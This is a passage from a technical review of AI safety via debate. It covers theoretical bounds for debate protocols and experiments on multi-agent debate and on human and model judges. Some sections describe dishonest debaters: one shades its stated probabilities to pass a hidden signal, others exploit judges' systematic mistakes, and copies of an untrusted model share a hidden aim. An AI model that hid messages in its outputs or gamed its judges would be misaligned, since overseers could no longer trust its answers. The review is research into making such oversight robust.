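- No protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human verdicts and knows nothing about how people reach them. If the argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ* at every split and its final claims are all different, a judge who wants to be right with probability 1 − *ε* needs at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*ᵈ verdicts. For 95% reliability in this example, that means 58.

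These guarantees hold for each question, not just on average, and Bob's method doesn't depend on Alice's strategy. He also doesn't need a probability for every combination of answers, so Alice can use many subclaims in one round. This makes the protocol much more practical than its predecessor.

The proof treats the judge's verdict on a final claim as correct by definition. If the judge instead wrongly rejected 1% of true final claims at random, an honest Alice would have only about a 15% chance of getting through 191 debates without a loss. The developers would then have to distinguish honest provers, who lose about 1% of the time, from dishonest ones, who lose perhaps 2.5% of the time, and that takes many more debates. Alice also still needs a stable argument, so Barnes's objection applies here too.

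### Judges who don't always give the same verdict

Holland and colleagues describe a version of doubly-efficient debate for judges whose verdicts vary. One debater goes through a computation and states the probability that each step will come out as 1. The two debaters jointly produce a random number that determines the step's outcome, and the other debater can stop the debate if it thinks the stated probability is wrong. The judge then collects many human verdicts on that step and rejects the claim if their average is too far from the stated probability.

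The computation must not be too sensitive to errors in the stated probabilities. If each is within *δ* of the truth, the probability of the final answer must be within *Kδ* of the truth, so *K* plays a similar role to *ρ*. With *K* = 1, the judge tolerates an error of up to one part in 600, or about 0.17 percentage points. In the proof, the judge uses 192 × 150² × ln 100 verdicts, or about 20 million, to check a dispute.

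This tolerance allows the shading that Holland and colleagues warn about. With *K* = 1, a debater can shift each probability by just under 1/2,400 to signal a hidden fact. If its opponent is honest and both debaters sample enough, its chance of winning still stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation gives the answer it defends.

A second theorem gives a lower limit on what the debater reveals. It assumes that the true probability of every step lies between 1% and 99%, and that the listener starts out unsure about the hidden fact. If the debater shades each probability by Δ over *T* steps, the amount revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T* until nearly everything has been revealed. Holland and colleagues write Δ*T* in their discussion, but the theorem and its proof support Δ²*T*. Using Δ*T* would make the danger look far greater. With Δ = 1/2,400,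 Δ*T* reaches 1 after 2,400 steps, while Δ²*T* takes 5.76 million steps.

Their remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average error over a window of recent steps. An honest debater defending a correct claim then wins at least 60% of the time, while one that shades its probabilities by enough wins less than 1%. The window must cover 256 steps to catch shading of 1/2,400. The formula in the proof implies that the judge would need about 11 billion verdicts for one such challenge. People writing proofs like this don't usually try to keep such numbers small, but even a thousandfold improvement would leave 11 million.

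A proper scoring rule might not help. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater may gain more from its hidden aim than it loses in accuracy. Under the logarithmic rule, misstating a 50% probability by 1/2,400 lowers the expected score by about a third of a millionth of a nat.

### Can a debater become less sure without losing?

In prover-estimator debate, Bob can revise his probabilities. Suppose he first gives a claim a 90% chance of being true, then sees Alice's subclaims and gives them probabilities that imply only 60%. Before seeing his new figures, Alice had to say whether 90% was too high or too low. On average, she gains 0.3 times the stake if she said "too high" and loses the same amount if she said "too low". When she can't predict which way he will move, Bob loses nothing on average by revising.

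Predictable revisions do hurt Bob. If he always starts at 90% and then backs down, Alice can learn to say "too high" every time, so he does better to state his doubts immediately than to admit them gradually. This treats revision more fairly than the 2018 rules do, because the penalty depends on whether the opponent could predict the change.

Alice has less freedom, because she must answer yes or no and can't withdraw her answer. If she realises it is wrong, she can call Bob's probabilities "about right" in every remaining round and neither gain nor lose from then on. This resembles Demski's scheme, in which conceding scores 0. Continuing to argue against a well-trained Bob would also earn her almost nothing on average, so she has little to gain or lose by stopping.

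The sampling protocol drops this option. Alice must declare each subclaim true or false, and a single false one can lose her the debate, even if she doubted it from the start. In doubly-efficient debate with a varying judge, a debater can give a step a 60% chance without penalty if that is close to the truth. But if it says 90% and then realises it should have said 60%, the rules don't let it correct the figure before its opponent challenges it.

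## Models that answer again after reading one another

In multi-agent debate, models read one another's answers and then answer again, with no penalty for changing an answer. They change their answers readily, but some of the answers they give up are right. This suggests that the zero-sum payoff is not the only obstacle to correcting mistakes.

### The first results

Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of a ChatGPT model and two rounds of debate. They compared debate with three methods that use less computation: a single answer, one copy reviewing its own answer, and a vote among three copies that never read each other's work.

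| Task | Single answer | Answer and self-review | Vote among three | Debate among three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with six two-digit numbers | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School mathematics problems | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |

The vote is the most important comparison because it also uses several copies but leaves out the exchange. Debate did much better than the vote on arithmetic. On the school problems it led by four points, with a margin of error of about four points on each figure. Du and colleagues also report gains on factual questions, but they give no vote results for those.

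In some examples, every copy of the model started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have done.

Models kept their own answers longer when the prompt described the other answers as "additional advice" than when it asked for an update "based off" them. Prompts that made models slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers. Du and colleagues found the models rather "agreeable" in general and suggested that training on human feedback may be the reason.

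### An agent that only counts answers

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that the exchange itself helps. In its model, an agent has a weight for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. The agent's belief in the right answer is that answer's share. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every peer that gave that answer.

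Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the only wrong one, so its belief is 0.6. It reads the answers of five peers, each of which is right with probability 0.6. (Choi and colleagues count an agent among its own peers, which doesn't affect the calculation.) On average, three of the five answers are right, so the agent's expected new belief is

(3 + 5 × 0.6) / (5 + 5) = 6/10 = 0.6.

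| Right answers among the five | Probability | Agent's new belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 |

The belief goes up about a third of the time and down about a third of the time, and these changes cancel out on average. This makes it a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief is a martingale whenever it equals the average belief of the peers the agent reads. This condition holds if all the agents are identical copies that read all the answers. The agents then don't tend to recover from a bad round. If only one of the five answers is right, every agent's belief drops to 0.4, and its expected value in later rounds stays at 0.4.

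A vote can still do better than a single agent. If five agents are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they debate for one round first, this falls to 66.7%, although each agent is still right 60% of the time on average. A drop in the agents' belief in the right answer lowers the vote's accuracy more than an equal rise increases it.

In the model, a group can also recover by chance after every member was wrong. If all five first answers are wrong, each agent's belief in the correct answer falls to 0.3, but the majority still has a 16% chance of being right in the next round. So a few such recoveries can't show that the discussion helped.

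The theorem assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them. It doesn't cover a model that reads another's working and finds the mistake in its own. Experiments can test whether models do this often enough to matter.

### Debate against a plain vote

Choi and colleagues tested debate among five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. In one format each copy read the answers of all the others, in another it read only some of them, and in the third a central copy combined the answers. They tested each format with two, three and five rounds.

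| Average over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of the nine debate versions | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote among five, without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

None of the nine debate versions beat the vote on average with either model. With Qwen, the gap comes almost entirely from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best debate version overall scored 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, that version averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded. Debate therefore seems to use more computation than a vote for about the same accuracy, at least on most of these tasks.

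The arithmetic result is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Choi and colleagues report that the average accuracy of individual agents barely changed during debates. But after three rounds in which every copy read all the others, Qwen's vote on arithmetic was right only 67% of the time. Even if two of the five copies had been right in every failed vote, the average copy would have been right at most 80% of the time, and probably much less. A single answer was right 81% of the time, so the exchange probably made the individual copies less accurate.

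Du and colleagues had found the opposite on arithmetic, where debate did much better than the vote. The two experiments used different models, questions and numbers of copies, so both results may be correct.

Debate scored higher than voting in some comparisons. For example, Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, and tested them on professional medicine. Two rounds of debate scored 84.2%, and the vote scored 82.4%.

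### Giving up right answers

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* has clearer evidence of harm. Its experiments put GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into ten different groups of three for two rounds of debate. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the accuracy of the vote fell after the debate in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8 points. Accuracy also fell in seven groups on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, but it rose in six groups on school mathematics. The largest drop was on MMLU, where the group of one Llama and two Mistral models went from 40% to 28%.

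Many of these changes are within the margins of error. A fall in all ten groups is harder to dismiss, though the groups share models and so aren't independent tests. The paper reports that models frequently changed right answers to wrong ones after reading their peers' responses, and tended to agree with flawed reasoning rather than challenge it.

Groups sometimes lost accuracy even when most of their members were stronger models. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini, by far the best of the three models, fell from 74.6% to 72.4% on CommonsenseQA when they debated with one Mistral. Choi and colleagues' counting model would predict a loss for the stronger members of a mixed group. An agent with a weight of 4 on the right answer and 1 on a wrong one has a belief of 0.8 in the right answer. If it reads five answers that are each right with probability 0.6, its expected belief falls to 0.7, while weaker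 agents gain from reading its answers.

Even the order of the answers can affect what models conclude from them, which would not happen if the models judged the answers on their reasoning alone. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the models with right answers last. This improved Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 22.8% on both a logic task and a geometry task, and GPT-4o-mini's by 3.2% to 4.0%.

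Zhang and colleagues' practical method puts the most popular answer last, because the right answer isn't known in advance. This improved Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the logic task by 8.8%. It should also make a wrong answer more persuasive when that answer is popular.

Choi and colleagues estimated how much accuracy debate could gain if models never gave up right answers. Once an agent gave the right answer, the researchers fixed that answer for the rest of the debate. With Qwen and five rounds, this raised average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.9%. The method needs an answer key, and it slightly overstates what debate can achieve, because agents with wrong answers try again every round and any answer they get right by luck is kept.

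They then used the majority answer in place of the answer key. Under one rule, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. Under another, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both rules scored about 76% over two rounds, against 73% for ordinary debate. That is still slightly below the vote without debate, so these rules seem to help mainly by making debate more like a vote.

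### Refusing to give up wrong ones

Models can also be too confident to revise their answers. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports as its main finding that both debaters expect to win. In the experiments, debaters bet on how likely they are to win, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version, the prompt tells a debater that its opponent is an identical copy with the same competence. Another version adds that the debater therefore has exactly a 50% chance of winning.

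This method measures overconfidence without anyone having to know which side is right. If one debater has to win, their chances of winning must add up to 100%, so two debaters that each bet 70 are overconfident by 20 points on average, whoever wins. In a further version the bets are public, which makes them harder to interpret because a debater might bet high to look convincing.

The same model can be overconfident about its chances when the prompt tells it to win and conform too easily when the prompt asks it to consider advice. Making models less likely to change their answers in general would protect wrong answers along with right ones. Giving more weight to answers that are more likely to be right would help.

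### Weighting answers by confidence

In Choi and colleagues' counting model, a right answer adds one to a count, just as a wrong answer does. A theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025), which Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, assumes that at least one early answer fits the truth better than it fits any alternative. A right answer therefore carries information that wrong answers lack. Agents that take this into account become more accurate, and under some further conditions debate beats a vote. The two theorems are compatible because they start from different assumptions.

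Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, try to supply that extra information by having each model state its confidence from 0 to 10. They prove that the expected belief in the right answer tends to rise if more confident answers are more likely to be right and models weight answers by confidence.

In the earlier example, suppose wrong answers come with less confidence, so the agent gives each right answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer a weight of 0.5. Its expected belief then rises from 0.6 to 0.66. If wrong answers come with more confidence instead and the weights are swapped, the expected belief falls to 0.54.

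Untrained models often express high confidence in wrong answers, so Zhu and colleagues train them with a version of the logarithmic scoring rule. The training also rewards models for answering correctly after reading the others' answers and confidence scores, so they can learn how much to trust a high score.

### Starting with more disagreement

Zhu and colleagues' other change affects only the start of the debate. They sample ten answers and keep five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. With this change, at least one starting answer was right in 91% of debates for Qwen2.5-7B, up from 79%, and in 90% for Llama-3.1-8B, up from 74%.

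Choosing more varied answers can also remove right ones. If eight of the ten answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, five random answers contain four right ones on average, but the most varied five contain only three. If nine answers share a mistake and one is right, a random five miss the right answer half the time, while the most varied five always include it. So variety should help most on hard questions, and Zhu and colleagues do find more natural variety, and larger gains from debate, on harder benchmarks.

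| Benchmark and model | Vote | Varied start | Stated confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Qwen | 90.8% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.2% |
| School mathematics, Llama | 87.0% | 86.3% | 88.2% | 89.0% |
| MMLU, Qwen | 76.4% | 74.3% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| MMLU, Llama | 71.1% | 68.7% | 72.0% | 71.3% |
| Graduate-level science, Qwen | 33.5% | 33.4% | 35.0% | 36.1% |
| Graduate-level science, Llama | 29.0% | 32.1% | 35.2% | 35.2% |

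On MMLU, a varied start alone did worse than the vote with both models. In ordinary debates, the variety of the starting answers was only very weakly correlated with the gain from debate (0.07 and 0.02). The paper's theorem about variety doesn't establish whether variety helps, because it assumes that debates with more distinct starting answers succeed at least as often as those with fewer.

Confidence has the more consistent results, but the comparison with the vote isn't entirely fair because the vote used models without the extra training. Zhu and colleagues also trained models to pick the best answer without rewarding them for stating confidence accurately. With a varied start, Llama trained this way scored 89.1% on school mathematics and 35.0% on the science questions, almost the same as with confidence. Part of the improvement therefore probably comes from practice at comparing answers,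 although Qwen gained more from confidence on several benchmarks.

### Training the private critique

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, train this comparison directly. They extend the counting model with a step they call *private critique*, in which an agent examines the answers it has read and adds some weight of its own before answering again. If the critique puts more weight on the right answer than the agent's current belief would, the expected belief rises by

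*δ* / (*S* + *C*),

where *δ* is this extra weight, *S* is the agent's total weight before the round, and *C* is all the weight that the round adds.

Suppose the agent with weights of 3 and 2 reads the same five answers and then adds two units of weight through critique. A neutral critique would put 1.2 of the two units on the right answer, matching the agent's belief of 0.6. If the critique puts 1.5 there instead, *δ* is 0.3 and the expected belief becomes 0.6 + 0.3/12 = 0.625. An equally good critique adds only 0.016 in the next round and 0.012 in the one after, because the agent's total weight keeps growing.

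The training works as follows:

1. The model answers a mathematics problem eight times.
2. The system picks two of the answers, either at random or by taking one example each of the two most common answers.
3. The model reads both and answers the problem again several times.
4. Every answer, before or after reading, earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

Liu and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, without steps 2 and 3. They tested five copies of each model on four mathematics benchmarks. With Qwen3-8B, one round of debate lowered the conventionally trained model's average from 54.2% to 53.6%, but raised the average of the model trained on the two most common answers from 56.7% to 61.6%. The gain from debate was 3.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.7 points for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

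This is probably the best evidence that models can learn to revise towards the truth, because both groups had reinforcement learning and debate helped one far more than the other. But debate still lowered Qwen3-4B's score on MATH500, the largest of the four benchmarks, by about a point. On the other three, accuracy typically rose in early rounds and later fell.

Liu and colleagues explain the later fall by the growing similarity of the answers. If the correlation between any two agents' answers is *r*, then *N* agents are worth about

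*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.7. As the agents read more of the same material, each may become slightly more accurate while the vote gets worse.

### Debating only when unsure

Yoa and colleagues use the exchange only for questions where it seems most likely to help. One model, the leader, first answers alone. The system then checks the probabilities the leader assigned to the words of its answer. If they indicate little uncertainty, the answer is final. Otherwise, a second model criticises the answer and the leader answers again. If the new answer is still uncertain, another model offers support, and as a last step the system can call on an expert model.

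On MATH-500 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, this method scored 87.2%, compared with 80.0% for a single answer, 86.4% for a vote among seven and 74.8% for ordinary debate. Its lead over the vote is only four problems out of 500, but it used about 1,100 tokens (pieces of text) per problem, while the vote used 5,200 and the debate 11,800. On the other benchmarks, it likewise had small or no gains in accuracy over the best alternative but used a fraction of the tokens.

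The method depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. In Yoa and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, answers were right 85.5% of the time when the model gave every word of the answer a probability of at least 99%, and 50.9% of the time when the lowest probability was under 50%. Low confidence is therefore a useful signal, but about one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong and would go unchecked. Yoa and colleagues' proof that selective debate improves accuracy also assumes that asking for help does no harm when no helper has the right answer. The drops in accuracy in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* suggest that this assumption may not always hold.

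### What applies to debate before a judge

A vote among copies of an untrusted model would repeat any error or hidden aim the copies share, so plain voting's success is no reason to replace judged debate with voting.

In multi-agent debate, models conform by giving up right answers even though nothing rewards them for agreeing. A debater that concedes to its opponent before a judge might also be giving up a right answer. So removing the penalty for conceding, as Demski proposed, would not be enough to make concessions trustworthy.

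Training models to revise well is harder to carry over to judged debate, because Zhu's and Liu's methods both reward answers that match a key, and judged debate is meant for questions that have no key. The reward would have to come from the judge, so the judge's mistakes would affect training. A model might learn to revise well on checkable problems and keep doing so on others, but these papers don't test that. Zhu and colleagues tested two benchmarks left out of training, but both consist of multiple-choice questions with known answers.

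The martingale theorem doesn't apply directly to a judge, who isn't a copy of the debaters and doesn't trade answers with them. The counting model still shows what a judge could learn without following the arguments. Suppose a judge starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, then hears two debaters, one assigned to each answer. Counting adds one to each side, so the judge's belief in the right answer moves from 0.6 to 4/7, or about 0.57. A judge who started out favouring the wrong answer would also move towards an even split. A judge who hears assigned debaters can therefore learn which answer is right only from their arguments.

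## Whether judges move to better answers

A debate should change the judge's mind, but only when the judge is wrong. A ten-point rise in accuracy can mean that ten judges in a hundred corrected a mistake and nobody else changed their answer, or that thirty corrected a mistake and twenty gave up a right answer. The second result is much worse for training, because twenty verdicts in every hundred would push a model away from the right answer.

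### Arguing over a text the judge can't see

In the early experiments, judges had little opinion to revise because they couldn't read the story they were asked about. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used AI debaters and science-fiction stories. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% without any arguments to 76%, and that of human judges from 60% to 88%, a gain of 28 points for both.

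A judge who hasn't read a story is close to guessing when choosing between two answers about it, so almost any true information about the story should help. If a debater quotes the sentence that settles the question, the judge only has to read it, but a good search tool could also find that sentence.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested mathematics, coding and logic questions, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller on these questions, and judges often did about as well answering alone. Debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. But in the open-role tests, where models chose which answer to defend, judges accepted wrong answers less often after a debate than after a consultancy.

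Elasky and colleagues conclude from these experiments that some of debate's early success came from retrieving evidence, not from better checking. In later experiments, judges therefore gave an opinion before the debate or saw the whole problem.

### People who disagreed about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges who already held strong opinions. From 650 candidates they chose 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They said whether a claim was true and how confident they were, both before and after three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant. The debaters and consultants were all copies of GPT-4o with reference sources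 to cite, and judges could question them.

| Judges and protocol | Sessions | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Sceptical, debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% | 19.9% | 14.9% |

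(Some figures in the last two columns follow from the accuracy figures and the share of judges who switched.)

Debate's advantage over consultancy in this experiment was that judges gave up fewer right answers. Across both groups, they went from right to wrong in 43 of 448 debates and 85 of 448 consultancies. They corrected wrong answers about as often in both formats, in 74 debates and 79 consultancies.

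The consultancy results suggest why. When a consultant argued for the truth and the judge was wrong, the judge switched to the right answer in about three quarters of sessions. When a consultant argued for a falsehood and the judge was right, the judge switched to the wrong answer in about half. In a debate, a judge who is right always has someone arguing for their answer.

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most. Their final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, compared with 4.7 points higher for sceptics. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, so the gaps differ mainly because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy and raised sceptics'. The paper's statistical test doesn't establish that judges' beliefs change the effect of the protocol (*p* = 0.13). Each person also judged several claims, so the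 896 sessions provide less independent evidence than sessions with 896 different people would.

Judges' confidence also mattered. Among judges who were right but not very confident, 11.8% gave up their answer after a debate and 40.7% after a consultancy. Among those who were wrong and very confident, a third changed their answer after a debate and 41.9% after a consultancy, but this difference could be due to chance. There is therefore no sign that debate is especially good at correcting confident mistakes.

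Judges' stated confidence was also more accurate after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives a claim and the claim's actual truth value, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

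Rahman and colleagues then replaced the human judges with models. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as the human judges' 70.1%. Its accuracy rose to 77.3% when the prompt gave it the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human participants, and to 78.5% when the debaters also knew these details. But the debaters were also GPT-4o, so this judge was no weaker than the models it was judging. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, a better test of weak supervision, was right 70.7% of the time after debate, 19 points higher than after consultancy. The researchers also tested model judges on claims about climate change to see whether the approach worked on another subject.

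### When a critic helps a model judge

Elasky and colleagues removed the advantage of hidden information by showing judges a programming problem or a visual puzzle together with a complete proposed solution. The judges had to decide whether the solution was right. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark that requires working out a rule from a few example grids and applying it to a new one. In the proposer-critic debates, the critic took a position and then both models argued for two rounds. In the consultancies, the proposer argued alone.

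Accuracy would be misleading here because most of the programming solutions were right. If 74% are right, a judge that accepts everything is 74% accurate but finds no mistakes. Elasky and colleagues therefore used *macro-F1*. An F1 score combines the share of cases a judge puts in a category that belong there with the share of cases belonging there that it finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. The judge that accepts everything scores about 85% on right solutions and zero on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is about 42%.

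| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate over consultancy | Change in acceptance of right solutions | Change in acceptance of wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | +1.8 | −35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +12.3 | −20.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +33.3 | +8.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | +0.9 | +4.5 |
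| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | +3.4 | −0.6 |

All changes are in percentage points. The last two columns show how the judge's verdicts changed when it saw the critic's opening as well as the solution. The main change for the Qwen3.5-35B judge was that it accepted fewer wrong solutions. Opus 4.5 had been rejecting too many right solutions. The critic's agreement led it to accept more of them, but it also accepted more wrong ones. These are net changes, so some individual verdicts may have moved the other way.

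The gain for the larger Qwen pair also depended on the judge's prompt. It fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, which is why gains across the three successful pairs range from about 7 to 16 points.

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the pairs where debate helped from those where it didn't. First, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the judge could already check solutions about as well as the critic, so the critic could add little. It isn't enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, because this was true of all five strong models, which solved 60% to 74% of the problems and scored 76% to 91% when checking solutions.

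Second, the judge has to test what the critic says. Suppose the critic claims that a program fails when its input list is empty. A judge can work through the program with an empty list, or it can report the critic's claim without checking it. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had done its own checking. In the three successful pairs, judges checked in at least 91% of the full debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and the Qwen3-4B judge's fell from 67% to 53%. Adding a critic seems to have led these two judges to summarise instead of checking.

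The two conditions failed together in both unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment can't show how much each matters on its own. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. A further test gives stronger evidence for the first condition. When the researchers gave the larger Qwen debates to a judge as strong as the debaters, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate scores hardly changed, but the stronger judge did much better without a critic.

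Checking can also lead a judge to a worse answer. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example of its own. In some debates, the judge accepted a correct solution after the openings, then rejected that solution because of a faulty counterexample it had invented, even though the critic had agreed with the proposer. Dropping these instructions in the simpler prompt raised the consultancy score from 69.2% to 77.4%, but the debate score only from 83.3% to 84.7%. Part of debate's original advantage over consultancy therefore came from a prompt that made consultancy worse.

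In the successful pairs, judges that saw the critic scored within three points of the critic itself. A judge that copied the critic would score about the same. The reviewed transcripts suggest that the judges were checking rather than copying, but a critic that tried to mislead them would be a better test. These critics were mostly trustworthy, and a protocol for supervising untrusted models has to work when the critics aren't.

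### The same debates before people and models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues had humans and weaker AI models judge debates on the same questions. They chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as exascale computers and mirror-image biological molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. One pair had a true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and a false statement that it paid for research into them and concluded that they weren't viable.

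Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defend one of two statements for three turns of up to 100 words. Before the debate, human judges answered a general question, such as whether anyone had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. The researchers used the answers to balance judges who started with a true general belief against those who started with a false one. The judges then chose between the two specific statements, read the debate and chose again. Each judge saw a single debate or consultancy.

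| Judge and protocol | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 5.1% | 5.6% |
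| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.8% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 2.6% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 3.6% | 11.5% |

The human results follow the same pattern as the COVID-19 study. About a fifth of judges went from wrong to right under either protocol, but far more gave up a right answer in consultancy than in debate. Across two experiments with different topics and debaters, debate's main advantage over a single adviser was therefore that fewer human judges gave up right answers.

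The human gain is statistically significant, but it comes from 92 people, 19 of whom went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. Their final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. People who started with a false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the false statement. The final gap of about nine points between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance in groups of this size.

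The paper's title overstates the contrast between people and models. Most of the models started with far fewer mistakes to correct. Of the people who began with a wrong answer, 35% changed to the right one, compared with 43% for GPT-5.2, 30% for GPT-4o and 18% for Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10 of its 16 mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up about 10% of its right answers, nearly the same rate as people, but it lost more accuracy because it had many more right answers to lose. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some models can correct themselves about as readily as people do.

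Among the smallest models, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 62.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 68.2% to 58.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, although only Gemma's fall was statistically significant. Llama and Gemma were so sensitive to the order of the arguments that they can't have been relying mainly on what the arguments said. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%.

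Carro and colleagues also tried to give models false beliefs to correct, by telling them in the prompt what they believed about the general topic. The effect of debate varied widely:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% to 20.2% right when it had a false belief.
- GPT-4o improved from 17.7% to 26.8%.
- GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.1% to 8.1%.

When assigned a true belief, all five of the larger models gained accuracy. So for GPT-5.2 and Claude, debate tended to strengthen whatever the prompt had told them to believe. But the prompt asked models both to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Unlike a person who is wrong about supersonic flight, the models had been told to take a false view. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, a model that kept its false belief may just have been following that instruction.

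Carro and colleagues propose that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already from their training data. When they had induced beliefs, their mistakes came from the prompt, not from missing facts. People knew little about the topics, so they had more to learn. This explanation also fits the hidden-story experiments, where model judges gained a lot. They tentatively add that the gap in ability between judge and debaters may need to be neither too small nor too large, with Claude Sonnet 4 perhaps too close to the debaters and the small models too weak to follow them. This second explanation is less convincing for people, who gained even though their gap was presumably the largest.

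In a further experiment, Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate had changed people's general view by asking them about a related statement afterwards. After a debate about 1970s policy, for example, they might ask whether the aircraft in an accident in 2000 was on a passenger flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, which wasn't significantly better than chance. The researchers think the benefit carried over, but the experiment was too small to show it.

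### Mistakes that several judges share

A dishonest debater can exploit a judge's mistakes if they are predictable rather than random. Carro and colleagues discuss a theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, which argues that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. The designers of prover-estimator debate had left this problem open. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a diverse jury could reduce the risk.

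Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on 10% of claims. If the mistakes are random and independent, a majority of three such judges is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three are wrong on the same 10% of claims, voting changes nothing, and a debater that can bring the dispute to one of those claims always wins. If each judge is instead predictably wrong on a different, unrelated 10%, a majority of three is wrong on 2.8% of claims and a majority of seven on only 0.3%. A diverse jury would leave a dishonest debater with far fewer false claims to exploit, though still some.

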